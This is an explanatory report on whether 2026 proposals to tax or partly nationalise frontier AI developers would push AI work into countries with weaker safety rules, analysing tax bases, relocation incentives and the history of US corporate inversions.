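# Would taxing or expropriating AI developers push AI development into countries with weaker safety rules?

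## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Only a handful exist, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most of the best known are American. In 2026, members of Congress, academics and some of the companies themselves proposed dozens of ways to tax this industry or give the public a share of it. Opponents often reply that the companies would move abroad. Some people fear that AI development would then settle in the countries with the weakest safety rules, so that a tax meant to spread the gains from AI would make AI more dangerous.

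Safety arbitrage, strictly, means placing AI development in a country because its safety rules are weaker. A company moving to avoid a tax could instead pick a country for its tax rate or cheap electricity and come under weaker safety rules by accident. The fear that taxing or expropriating AI developers would push development into such countries covers both cases.

### What a frontier developer uses, and what a safety rule can require

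The biggest item is compute, meaning chips and data centres. A developer needs chips to train an AI model and again every time a user sends it a query. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, add energy, water, data and talent, and argue that frontier work requires all of these at a scale smaller rivals cannot readily match. For instance, Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, which are fragments of text such as words.

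Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Weights can be very expensive to produce, but anyone who obtains the file containing them can copy it. The weights of an earlier Meta model leaked in March 2023, and Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes the derivative models that followed.

AI developers also need capital. West (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, put the data-centre spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $130.65 billion for the first quarter, 71 per cent more than a year earlier. The four expected to spend roughly $700 billion over the year. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that the specialist developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. They rely on money from investors and customers.

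Safety rules can place different kinds of duties on such a company. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, sketches a law that would bar developers from imposing intolerable risks on society when developing or deploying their systems, and would require them to guard their models against theft. Since July 2023, according to Abiri, China has required security assessments and content reviews before companies deploy generative models. A duty to prevent theft applies where the weights are stored, while a review before release applies where the company offers the product. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives a reason for aiming frontier rules at the few large companies that make the advances, which is that they can best bear the cost. Many of the tax proposals would fall on the same companies.

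### The proposals of 2026

Ramzanali sorts 34 possible taxes by who would pay them, from data-centre operators and chip importers to employers who automate jobs. Some of these taxes matter more for relocation than others.

A compute tax is a levy on computing resources, measured, for example, in hours of chip time or data-centre electricity. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht follows the economists Korinek and Lockwood in distinguishing a tax on the stock (the chips and data centres) from a tax on the flow (the computing done with them).

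A token tax charges for AI use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested one, and so did Tom Steyer while running for governor of California, at "a fraction of a cent" per unit (Bloomberg Government, *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, 2026). In August, Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would tax tokens at a rate that follows the unemployment rate and spend the money on jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). One problem is that every company defines its own tokens, so the same prompt can yield different counts on different models (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, 2026).

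Data centres are the easiest tax target to locate. Senator Ron Wyden's October draft bill would put an excise tax on their operators and withdraw several federal tax breaks, including the upfront deduction for equipment costs, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres above one megawatt, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Virginia's lawmakers have already approved a tax on data-centre electricity, apparently the first in the country.

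A windfall-profits tax takes a share of profit above an ordinary level. Faivre and Cen think it may suit developers whose models create diffuse risks, because nobody has to trace a harm to a particular model. For the same reason, it would not discourage any particular harmful use.

Public wealth funds would hold assets on citizens' behalf. OpenAI proposed one in April to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Senator Mark Kelly wants AI companies to pay into an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers, but he hasn't settled whether the payment would be a tax.

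The most far-reaching proposals involve public ownership. The best known is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which would take half the stock of the largest AI companies as a one-time tax. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, prefers giving the government a golden share, which carries control rights, and raises the possibility of regulating the companies as public utilities. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues for the position in its title. Some executives take the prospect seriously. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, warned in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" (Fortune, 2026).

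President Trump has floated a tax meant to keep data centres in the United States. On November 20 he said he would block American companies from building them overseas, or impose a "tremendous tax" on those that did. *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) adds that Trump had not yet discussed the idea with his own officials, and that Congress holds the power to impose federal taxes.

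Europe has produced fewer proposals. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, called in 2024 for taxing AI across Europe but admitted he was unsure how. Coy's *Everyone Wants to Tax A.I* mentions a British plan for public shareholding similar to Sanders's. So for now, "leaving" nearly always means leaving the United States.

### Who expects developers to leave, and who doubts it

Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, told the news service The Center Square that the Sanders bill "could trigger offshoring to reduce the tax burden". Alternatively, he said, companies that stayed might be at a disadvantage against the rest of the world. This is a different prediction, because developers would lose business without moving.

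ITIF is more categorical in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*. It argues that a compute tax "would only ensure that AI investment and innovation are directed elsewhere", and names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places already drawing data centres or hoping to. The Tax Foundation makes the narrower point that Wyden's plan to withdraw tax breaks might drive data centres overseas, because it would not apply to investment outside the United States. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy also quotes, warns that if Americans block data centres the business "picks up overseas instead". But his warning is about blocking data centres. On subsidies, he sides with the industry's critics and predicts that companies will build data centres without subsidies.

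These four objections concern jobs, revenue and American leadership, not safety. The safety half of the claim comes from a separate argument about regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. Abiri, who reports the warning, is sceptical of it and cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford's finding that Europe lags in technology mainly because of shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, and far less because of digital regulation. In April 2025 OpenAI told the British government that companies choose where to train models based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". It did not list tax by name, though infrastructure cost could well include it.

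The full claim combines a prediction about tax with a prediction about regulation, and evidence for one does not support the other. A company might move to avoid a tax but choose a country with strict safety rules, or it might accept the tax but leave because of its home country's safety rules.

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that a company wanting to escape the American government's leverage would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it, and that the president could stop most of that under existing export-control and emergency powers. A reader objected that a developer need not run its own data centres and could move to Europe while still renting American ones. This doesn't rebut the essay, because a company that rents American data centres is still within the American government's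 reach. But the objection does matter for taxes, because a company that only wants a smaller tax bill may be able to leave nearly everything where it is.

### Five things that can move

"Leaving" could refer to a change in any of five things, and a company can often move one without the rest.

A company's legal home is the country whose law and tax system treat its parent company as domestic. It can change this through an inversion, which puts a foreign parent on top but leaves the owners and operations largely the same. The researchers might notice no change except a new company name in their contracts.

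Companies can move profit even more easily through profit shifting, which means booking it in a low-tax country without moving the work that earned it. Wamhoff and colleagues say technology companies do this particularly aggressively, and they expect AI companies to do the same. The loss-making developers have little profit to shift so far, but Google has more because its other businesses make large profits.

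People can emigrate with or without their employer. Many in this field have already moved country once. Abiri cites a count from 2022 in which 47 per cent of top AI researchers had done their undergraduate degrees in China. Trade-secret law and employment contracts limit the specific information that departing researchers may disclose, but do not stop them from using their general skill and experience in a new job.

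Compute is harder to move. Companies can ship chips, but compute probably "moves" more often when the next data centre is built in another country. A new data centre in Brazil is still weak evidence that a company has left California, because companies build abroad for other reasons. ITIF attributes the current interest in foreign sites to American policymakers' resistance to data centres, which is different from a tax. And a colleague of Bragg notes that companies often need foreign data centres anyway, for reliability, for fast responses and to obey laws that keep data within a country.

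Foreign developers can gain market share even if no company relocates. If a tax makes American models more expensive, customers may switch to foreign ones. This is the second of Magness's two predictions. It is called leakage, the growth of an activity abroad because a government taxed or restricted it at home.

These five differ greatly in how much they affect safety. Moving people or compute can change where AI is built. Changing a company's legal home or where it books profit mostly affects tax revenue, unless a safety law depends on where the company is incorporated. When a home developer loses market share, it stays where it is, but its foreign rivals, which operate under their own governments' rules, earn more revenue.

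### The chain the claim needs

For a tax or a government takeover to push a developer's work under weaker safety rules, four things must all be true:

1. The burden is large enough to prompt a move.
2. The move is possible.
3. The destination has weaker safety rules.
4. Those rules depend on where development happens.

People can easily overestimate how likely a chain like this is, because each link may sound plausible alone. For illustration, if each of the four links had a 70 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a chance of about 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The total would be higher if one link were nearly certain, but close to zero if one link had almost no chance, however likely the other three were.

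The proposals differ greatly in how much they would take from developers. Salinas's electricity tax would raise each year about a quarter of one per cent of what four companies planned to invest in 2026, and those four would not be the only ones paying it. Handing over half of a company's stock would be a far larger burden. But a developer gains by moving only if the move gets it out of the tax and saves more than it costs, and whether it can escape the tax depends heavily on what is taxed. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that imports AI services and taxes the value its residents get from them. The tax still raises about 3.7 per cent of output when the share of computing done at home is cut from 100 to 20 per cent. That result follows almost from the definition of the tax, and the model simply assumes that the servers move, so it is not evidence of how companies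 behave. It does show that the offshoring objection applies much more to taxes on the provider or the servers than to taxes on use. Faivre and Cen likewise expect data-centre taxes to push computing elsewhere and regard consumption as harder to relocate, though they add that a token tax would largely miss the training of new models. Testing this link therefore requires looking at the design of each tax and at what companies did when other taxes rose.

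Whether a developer can move depends on which of the five things it has to take with it. Past inversions and profit shifting are evidence about companies' legal and accounting moves. The evidence on people is where founders and researchers went after tax rises, and the evidence on compute is the cost and delay of building elsewhere. Earlier government takings of companies suggest what owners can still move abroad once the state wants a share. The government can also forbid a move, and Redwood's argument depends on that power.

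The claim requires that safety rules be weaker in the destination than at home. Countries outside the West may also restrict developers. Abiri reports that China's mandatory security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months. The home country's rules may be thin as well, in which case a developer would escape little by leaving. Whether the destination's rules are weaker depends on the laws in force in the United States and in the likely destinations, and on how seriously each government enforces them. Governments could close any gap with a minimum safety standard, a set of duties that several countries agree to impose on frontier developers, if it covered the places a developer could realistically go.

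The assumption people most often leave out is that safety rules depend on where the work is done. A market-access rule binds anyone who sells in a country, wherever they made the product. A developer that moved its training abroad would still have to obey such a rule or give up the customers, and for most companies the American or European market is a lot to give up. But a government may struggle to inspect a training run in another country or check how well a foreign data centre protects the model's weights, and a rule about sales may never cover a model that a company uses only internally. The effect of moving therefore depends on whether each duty in the safety laws applies to the product, the company or the place of work.

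The claim could also hold through lost market share, which requires fewer steps than relocation because no developer has to leave. The tax only has to raise a developer's costs enough for foreign rivals to gain customers, and those rivals have to operate under weaker safety rules. The relevant evidence is how close the rivals are to the taxed developer and how readily customers switch.

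## Which taxes give a developer a reason to leave?

A developer has a reason to leave if it can avoid a 5 per cent tax by renting servers abroad, but not if it would owe the same 50 per cent tax from anywhere in the world. Whether it can avoid a tax by moving depends on the tax base, meaning the thing a government measures and charges for, such as electricity, profit or sales. Auerbach, Devereux and Simpson, in *Taxing Corporate Income*, sort business taxes by whether the base is located where a company produces, where the company or its shareholders are resident, or where its final customers are. That location determines what a developer would have to move to avoid the tax.

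### What has to move

| Tax on | What has to move to escape it | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, electricity or data centres | The computing | Headquarters, staff and customers |
| Profit | The booked profit, or the work behind it where the law prevents profit shifting | Often everything except the accounts |
| Sales to local customers | Nothing helps except giving up the customers | Everything |
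| Owners' personal wealth | The owners' tax residence | The whole company |
| The company's own shares (an equity levy) | The company's legal home, plus whatever else the law demands | Depends on the law |

Taxes on production are the easiest to escape by building in another country. Before Senator Wyden's October draft bill, his Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee published a white paper, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. It proposed a tax of a low single-digit percentage of an operator's gross receipts from American data centres. All but the largest operators would get an exemption for equipment installed before 2024, so the tax would fall mostly on new data centres, which are the easiest to put in another country because they haven't been built yet. The staff left open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers, and suggested that obstacles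 other than tax might limit this kind of avoidance. They were firmer about data centres in space. American customers would have to withhold the tax from their payments to the operator. Congress could apply the same method to a data centre in Canada, which would make the tax depend on who buys the computing rather than where it happens.

A profit tax may lead a developer to report its profits in another country while moving little of its actual work. Bares, Devereux and colleagues (2026) point out in *The impact of the global minimum tax on incentives for business location* that this profit shifting lowers the tax a company effectively pays in a high-tax country, which makes that country more attractive for real work. A government that stops profit shifting may therefore collect more revenue but also give companies more reason to relocate.

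A tax on sales gives a developer no reason to leave, because it is owed where the customer is. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make this their main argument for a token tax. If the rate were 10 per cent and a provider billed a customer in Greece one dollar for tokens, the provider would owe the Greek government ten cents, wherever its servers were. Cloud companies would count the tokens and report them. If the count proved unreliable, the tax office would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. The tax would be harder to collect from a business that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, since there would be no cloud company to count the tokens. Irwin and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem and suggest an international registry of advanced chips. They also expect opposition from the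 US government, which has threatened tariffs against countries that tax American digital services.

Auerbach and colleagues proposed a broader tax of this kind, a destination-based cash-flow tax, which works like a value-added tax but lets companies deduct wages. The government taxes imports and refunds the tax on exports, so a developer's tax bill doesn't depend on where it trains its model. Under an American version, a developer would owe the full tax on access sold in Texas even if it trained the model in the United Arab Emirates, and would owe the United States nothing on access sold in France even if it trained the model in Texas.

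An ordinary wealth tax applies to people, so a founder can escape it by emigrating without moving the company. An equity levy also reduces the owners' wealth, but it takes new shares from the company, which dilutes every shareholder equally. A founder who moved abroad would lose as much as one who stayed, so the company itself would have to leave to avoid the levy.

### Profit that a company can earn in only one place

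Investors need some minimum return before they will fund a project. Economists call this the normal return, and they call any profit above it rent. Location-specific rent is the part of that rent that a company can earn only in a particular place. Oil is the standard example, because a company that wants Norwegian oil has to drill in Norway. A government can tax location-specific rent heavily without driving the company away, as long as the company keeps more than it could earn elsewhere.

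Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend taxing rent because it is by definition more than the company needed to do the work, but their formal model has no foreign country. When companies can choose between countries, it matters whether they can earn the rent elsewhere. Auerbach and Devereux (2017), in *Cash-Flow Taxes in an International Setting*, model three sources of rent: a fixed resource at the place of production, managerial skill that can move, and a fixed resource where the customers are. For a frontier developer, a large grid connection is an example of the first, and access to American buyers is an example of the third. Weights and technical know-how are more like managerial skill, because a company could use them in many countries. A heavy tax on the profits from them where the work is done could therefore drive the work out, even if those profits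 are enormous.

A second difficulty is that some apparent rent is a reward for risk. Suppose four developers each spend $10 billion, three fail completely, and the fourth takes in $44 billion. The winner's profit is $34 billion, but the four together spent $40 billion and made only $4 billion. If the government took half the winner's profit, investors who had backed all four would end up with $27 billion, a loss of $13 billion, and anyone who had foreseen the tax would have put the money elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood propose treating gains and losses alike. If the government also refunded half of each loser's spending, it would collect $17 billion, pay out $15 billion and keep $2 billion, half of the group's true profit. They admit this is hard in practice. A windfall tax without refunds might not make the developer that had already won leave, but it would give the founders of the next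 one a reason to start in another country.

### Average and marginal rates

The headline rate is a poor guide to how much tax will affect a decision. In *Evaluating tax policy for location decisions*, Devereux and Griffith find that when a company chooses one site from several, its choice depends on the effective average tax rate, the share of the whole project's profit paid in tax. Once the company has chosen a country, how much it invests there depends on the effective marginal tax rate, which applies to a project that only just earns the normal return.

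The marginal and average rates can differ a lot. Suppose investors require a return of 8 per cent, and a country taxes only profit above that level, at 30 per cent. A developer whose $100 million data centre earns $8 million a year owes nothing, so the marginal rate is zero and the tax does not stop the project. If the data centre earns $40 million, the developer owes 30 per cent of the remaining $32 million, or $9.6 million, an average rate of 24 per cent. In a second country that taxes the same profit at 15 per cent, it would owe $4.8 million. The marginal rate is zero in both countries, but the developer would keep $4.8 million more a year in the second.

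Devereux and Griffith's average rate is a weighted mean of the marginal rate and an adjusted version of the headline rate. The more profitable a project is, the more weight the headline rate gets. Investors in frontier developers are counting on very large profits, so generous deductions alone may not keep those developers at home.

Deductions affect how much companies build. Korinek and Lockwood note that when a company can deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out, and also deduct interest, the marginal tax rate on investment funded by borrowing can fall below zero and become a subsidy. Wyden's plan to withdraw the upfront deduction for data centres would raise this rate. Companies might then build fewer American data centres even if none considered leaving.

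Sanders's equity levy would affect both decisions. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. A company would have to give the government half its stock at the start, then another new share for each one it later sold to investors or gave to employees. If investors then put $10 billion into a developer, the company would be worth $10 billion more, but half of that would belong to the government. The investors' money would have to double in value before private shareholders as a group broke even. A company could avoid this extra charge by borrowing or reinvesting its profits to grow, but that would be harder for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rely on investors' money.

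### When does moving pay?

According to Bares and colleagues, a company choosing between two countries should pick the one where its project would be worth more after tax. We can use this rule to calculate how much pre-tax value the company could lose by moving and still have more left after tax.

Let V be the developer's value before tax if it stays. Moving destroys a fraction d of that value through lost staff, delays, cancelled contracts and so on. The effective average tax rate is h at home and a abroad. Then the owners keep:

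- V × (1 − h) if the company stays;
- V × (1 − d) × (1 − a) if it moves.

Moving pays when the second amount is larger. V cancels out, which leaves (1 − d) × (1 − a) > 1 − h. Rearranged, this is:

**d < (h − a) / (1 − a)**

A reasonable figure for a is 15 per cent, the rate of the global minimum tax. The federal tax on corporate profit is 21 per cent. With an equity levy, the private owners would keep half of the remaining 79 per cent, or 39.5 per cent, so the combined rate would be 60.5 per cent.

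| Tax at home | Home rate (h) | Moving pays if it destroys less than |
|---|---|---|
| Profit tax of 21% | 21% | 7% of the company's value |
| Profit tax of 31% | 31% | 19% |
| 50% equity levy plus 21% profit tax | 60.5% | 54% |

With no new tax (the top row), a developer already has a reason to move to a 15 per cent country if it would lose less than 7 per cent of its value by moving. A ten-point increase would raise that limit to about 19 per cent, which is still low for a business in which a company can lose its lead through a few months' delay. But under the equity levy, the owners would gain from moving even if the company lost half its value in the process.

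These figures use headline rates, and deductions would usually make the effective rates lower. They also use a single value of d, which surely differs between companies. A start-up with thirty employees and no data centre would lose far less by leaving than Google would. Under the Senate bill, such a start-up would also have time to leave before its AI receipts reached $200 million.

Moving has other costs. Let c be the cost of the move itself, and e an exit tax, meaning a tax on the gains a company has built up by the time it leaves, both as fractions of V. Let p be the chance that the government blocks the move after the company has already spent c. Now moving pays only when:

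**d < (h − a − e − c / (1 − p)) / (1 − a)**

Dividing c by 1 − p accounts for the risk that a company pays for a move the government then blocks. If the government blocks half of all attempts, companies on average pay the cost of moving twice for every move that succeeds. Suppose c is 3 per cent, e is 5 per cent and p is 50 per cent. The limit for the 31 per cent profit tax drops from 19 to about 6 per cent, so these modest obstacles would remove most of the reason to leave. For the equity levy, the limit drops only from 54 to 41 per cent, and offsetting a levy that large would require a much heavier exit tax.

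A government can deter a move more effectively by making the levy follow the company than by raising the cost of leaving. If a developer would owe half its stock either way, its owners would compare half of 79 per cent at home with half of 85 per cent of a smaller company abroad. The levy halves both amounts, so the largest loss of value at which moving still pays falls from 54 per cent to 7 per cent, the same as with no levy. If the home country's profit tax follows the company too, the rate after the move is no lower than before, and any loss of value from moving would leave the owners worse off.

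Sanders's bill attempts this. It would treat a developer that had moved its parent company abroad as American for tax purposes if its former shareholders still owned more than half of it, or if its management and a significant part of its business remained in the United States. But it would exempt a company with substantial business activity in its new home country. A developer therefore could not avoid American tax treatment through paperwork alone, but it might do so by moving enough real work abroad. The exemption would reward the kind of move that is more worrying for safety, although such a move also destroys more value.

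### Should governments tax compute now?

Korinek and Lockwood's case against taxing compute early does not depend on developers leaving. They divide AI's economic effects into two stages. In the first, AI replaces much human labour, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of output for their own purposes, such as building more data centres.

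In the first stage, they argue, governments should tax AI when people consume it, but not when businesses use it. Compute is used in drug research, weather forecasting and thousands of other things, so taxing it makes all of them more expensive and discourages investment in producing more compute. *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter version of the work, compares a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into the analysis.) In Coy's example of this view, a government should tax someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter, but not someone who uses it for an advertising campaign.

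Compute taxes become more useful in the second stage, because income and consumption taxes would miss much of what AI systems produce. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI to harvesting a growing tree, since taking too much now would leave less to take later. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on AI capital is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's consumption relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 per cent.

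Supporters of a compute tax often have aims other than raising revenue efficiently. The economist Simon Johnson, whom Albrecht quotes, calls it a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Korinek himself, in work with Joseph Stiglitz, found that when redistribution is costly, taxing technology that replaces workers can be worthwhile because it steers inventors towards technology that helps workers. Korinek and Lockwood also leave taxes meant to reduce harm from AI, including existential risk, out of their analysis. A government that taxed compute to reduce frontier training would welcome the fall in investment that they warn about. But it would have far more reason to fear relocation, since training that moved abroad would be just as dangerous and harder to supervise.

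Bayesian Investor's *Compute Tax* (2026) defends the tax as an emergency measure. The author agrees with Albrecht that it is inefficient, but worries that AI could displace workers so suddenly that tax revenue would collapse and cause a debt crisis. The plan first raises other taxes about as far as the author thinks they can go, with a 30 per cent value-added tax, a 2 per cent tax on land value and a 35 per cent corporate rate. A temporary compute tax would then help to fill the remaining gap of a trillion dollars. The author accepts that compute would relocate in the long run, but argues that data centres take years to move and that many need to be near their users to respond quickly.

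This reply works better for existing data centres than for new ones, and a training run does not have to be near customers. The plan also depends on companies believing the tax is temporary. Few would build abroad to avoid a tax they expected to end within two years. If they expected it to last, they might start looking for foreign sites as soon as Congress began debating it.

A compute tax may also raise little revenue. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, observe that such a tax shrinks its own base, because it discourages training and because training keeps getting more efficient. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a developer who halves the calculations needed to write the same website code. A tax on calculations then brings in half as much, while a tax on tokens brings in the same amount. Korinek, according to Albrecht, thinks a compute tax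 "would raise a little bit of money". That revenue would not justify the risk of moving frontier training abroad, unless the purpose of the tax was to slow training.

### Credits for safety spending

A government can also use the tax system to pay for safety directly. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), estimate that developers invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI systems powerful than in making them safe. They propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a rule that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. They argue that a credit can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable, so it avoids the objection that regulation would handicap American companies competing with China.

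A credit for safety research would probably do little to keep a developer in the country. Suppose a developer facing the 31 per cent profit tax spends 2 per cent of its value on safety research and gets half of that back. Its effective tax rate falls by one point, and the largest loss it would accept in order to move falls only from about 19 to 18 per cent. But the credit halves what the developer pays for safety research, so it may well do more of it. If the credit covered only research done in the United States, the developer would also have a reason to keep its safety researchers there, though not necessarily its training runs.

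A tax credit for safety research that only reduced a tax bill would be worth nothing to OpenAI and Anthropic until they made a profit. Auerbach and colleagues describe how Britain dealt with a similar problem in its tax relief for research. In 2007–08, small and medium-sized companies that were making losses could take the relief in cash. Defining safety research would be harder. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer but also easier to sell, and a developer would be tempted to claim the credit for work it would have done anyway. If the rule for taking benefits back also applied to companies that moved their work abroad, it would act as an exit tax, capped at the credits they had claimed.

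## When companies are taxed, what do they move?

A company can change its legal home or its accounts without disturbing its work, so it loses very little value. This means d is close to zero in the formula for when moving pays, and a tax saving of a few per cent can be enough to justify the change. American companies have made such moves since 1983, and their experience is some of the best evidence on whether the real work moves too.

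### An inversion, step by step

The simplest way to put a foreign parent on top of a company is what Marples and Gravelle (2021), in *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers*, call a "naked" inversion. If an American company chose Bermuda, which has no corporate income tax, it would go roughly like this:

1. The company sets up a subsidiary in Bermuda.
2. The company's shareholders exchange their shares for shares in the subsidiary.
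3. The subsidiary is now the parent, and the American company belongs to it. The same people own the group in the same proportions.
4. The group places its new foreign business under the Bermudan parent, where the United States does not tax the profit.
5. The parent lends money to the American company, which deducts the interest from its American profit.

Tax lawyers call the last step earnings stripping, and it can reduce tax even on sales to American customers. Suppose the American company earns $100 million and pays $30 million of it as interest to a parent in a country with a 15 per cent tax rate. At the American rate of 35 per cent that applied until the end of 2017, the group would have saved $10.5 million in American tax and owed $4.5 million abroad, a gain of $6 million. At today's American rate of 21 per cent, it would gain only $1.8 million.

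The earliest case in the Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) is McDermott International, an engineering and construction company that moved its tax residence from Texas to Panama in 1983 but kept its headquarters in Houston. The office also compared the accounts of 26 companies before and after inversions like this one. Their worldwide tax fell from an average of 29 per cent of earnings to 18 per cent in the first year, which saved them an average of $45 million each. Their American tax fell by about $65 million and their foreign tax rose by about $20 million, as we would expect if they were also moving American profit abroad. Results varied widely, and some companies' tax rates rose.

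### The 2004 law

By the early 2000s, inversions to Bermuda and the Cayman Islands were getting press coverage. Congress responded with the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which added section 7874 to the tax code. Under that section, an inverted company's tax treatment depends on how much of the new foreign parent the old American company's shareholders own.

| Former shareholders own | Result |
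|---|---|
| 80% or more | The United States keeps taxing the parent as an American company |
| 60% to just under 80% | The parent counts as foreign, but the company cannot use past losses or foreign tax credits to reduce the tax on assets it transfers abroad |
| Less than 60% | Section 7874 does not apply |

A naked inversion leaves the former shareholders owning all of the new parent, so it no longer saves any tax. Senator Sanders's bill would lower the top ownership threshold to just over half. The two remaining routes were to merge with a sufficiently large foreign company or to move to a country where the company already did substantial business.

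The merger route is hard for a very valuable company. To get its shareholders' stake in the merged company below 80 per cent, it needs a foreign partner worth more than a quarter as much as itself, and to get the stake below 60 per cent, more than two-thirds as much. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was aiming to list its shares at a valuation of $1 trillion. At that price it would need a partner worth over $250 billion to escape the 80 per cent rule and over $667 billion to escape the 60 per cent rule. Very few foreign companies are that large, and one that is might not want to be the junior partner.

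The second route depends on the definition of substantial business. The Treasury first set the threshold at 10 per cent of a company's worldwide activity. Marples and Gravelle report that the insurer Aon and the oil drillers Ensco and Rowan used this exemption to move to Britain, which had stopped taxing its companies' foreign profit in 2009. In 2012 the Treasury raised the threshold, and a company now needs 25 per cent of its employees, payroll, tangible assets and income in the new country.

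This would be a real relocation for a frontier developer. OpenAI announced 200 new jobs in Dublin in October, which will bring its total in Ireland to 450, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI to create 200 jobs in Dublin* (2026). Those 450 jobs would be a quarter of the staff at a company of 1,800, and OpenAI is much larger. Like the exemption in Sanders's bill, this one rewards companies for moving real work.

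### The merger wave and its end

The Congressional Budget Office counted 60 completed inversions from 1983 to 2015. One came before 1994, 48 between 1994 and 2013, four in 2014 and seven in 2015. At least six more followed in 2016. The 2004 law stopped inversions only until 2005.

The number of inversions is a poor guide to their importance. The six companies that inverted in 1999 had total assets of only $13 billion. In the first nine months of 2014, ten companies with combined assets of about $300 billion announced that they were considering inversions. Together they were larger than all 48 companies that had inverted over the previous two decades. More than half of those assets belonged to Pfizer, the drug company, which wanted to merge with its British rival AstraZeneca.

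The Treasury issued new rules that September. Some companies had been getting below the 80 per cent threshold by merging with a foreign partner made larger by bank deposits, or by paying an unusually large dividend before the merger to shrink themselves. The Treasury said it would ignore both when it calculated ownership. It also blocked a type of loan that let the new parent use the group's untaxed foreign profit. Only four of the ten companies completed their inversions, though the rules were not the only reason the others didn't. Walgreens, the pharmacy chain, had already dropped its plan in August under public pressure, and Pfizer and AstraZeneca failed to agree on a merger.

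Pfizer tried again in November 2015 with Allergan, an Irish company. The St. Louis Fed's *A Look at Corporate Inversions, Inside and Out* values the merger at $160 billion. Pfizer's shareholders would have owned 56 per cent of the combined company, below the 60 per cent threshold. But Allergan had grown to its size by buying a series of American companies. On April 4, 2016, the Treasury announced that it would disregard foreign shares that came from buying American companies in the previous three years. By one estimate, this raised Pfizer's share to about 70 per cent. Pfizer withdrew two days later.

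This is strong evidence that a narrow rule can stop a very large company from leaving on paper, because neither Pfizer's tax rate nor its business reasons for the merger had changed. Irish acquisitions of American businesses also fell, from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017, according to Marples and Gravelle. Most of that fall came before Congress cut the corporate tax rate.

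In December 2017, Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent and, in the same law, changed how the United States taxes foreign profit. Previously, an American company could put off the tax until it brought the profit home. Now it owed tax each year, but at first on only half of the profit above a 10 per cent return on its buildings and equipment. The tax on the profit above that return was therefore about 10.5 per cent before credits for foreign tax. Both changes reduced what a company could gain by inverting.

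The law also imposed a one-time tax of 8 or 15.5 per cent on the large untaxed profits that companies had built up abroad. A company that inverts before December 22, 2027 has to pay 35 per cent on those profits instead. This penalty may discourage Google's parent, Alphabet, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic, which didn't exist in 2017.

Marples and Gravelle found few inversions after the law. The insurer Assurant changed a planned merger to keep its headquarters in the United States. Foreign purchases of American companies were 25 per cent lower in 2018 and 2019 than in the previous two years, while American purchases of foreign companies were 50 per cent higher.

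### Did the work follow?

Marples and Gravelle conclude that US companies that moved their legal homes abroad in the early inversions typically kept their headquarters in the United States and did not systematically move capital or jobs. This is unsurprising, since few of them had reason to operate factories or laboratories in Bermuda.

The later mergers are harder to judge. When the manufacturer Eaton bought the Irish-registered company Cooper in 2012, it expected to save $535 million a year by 2016, with $165 million coming from tax and most of the rest from ordinary merger savings. Companies often close offices and factories after merging, so jobs lost after such an inversion may have nothing to do with tax. A new headquarters abroad also may not replace the old one. When Burger King merged with the coffee chain Tim Hortons in 2014, the combined company put its headquarters in Canada,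 but Burger King's own head office stayed in Miami.

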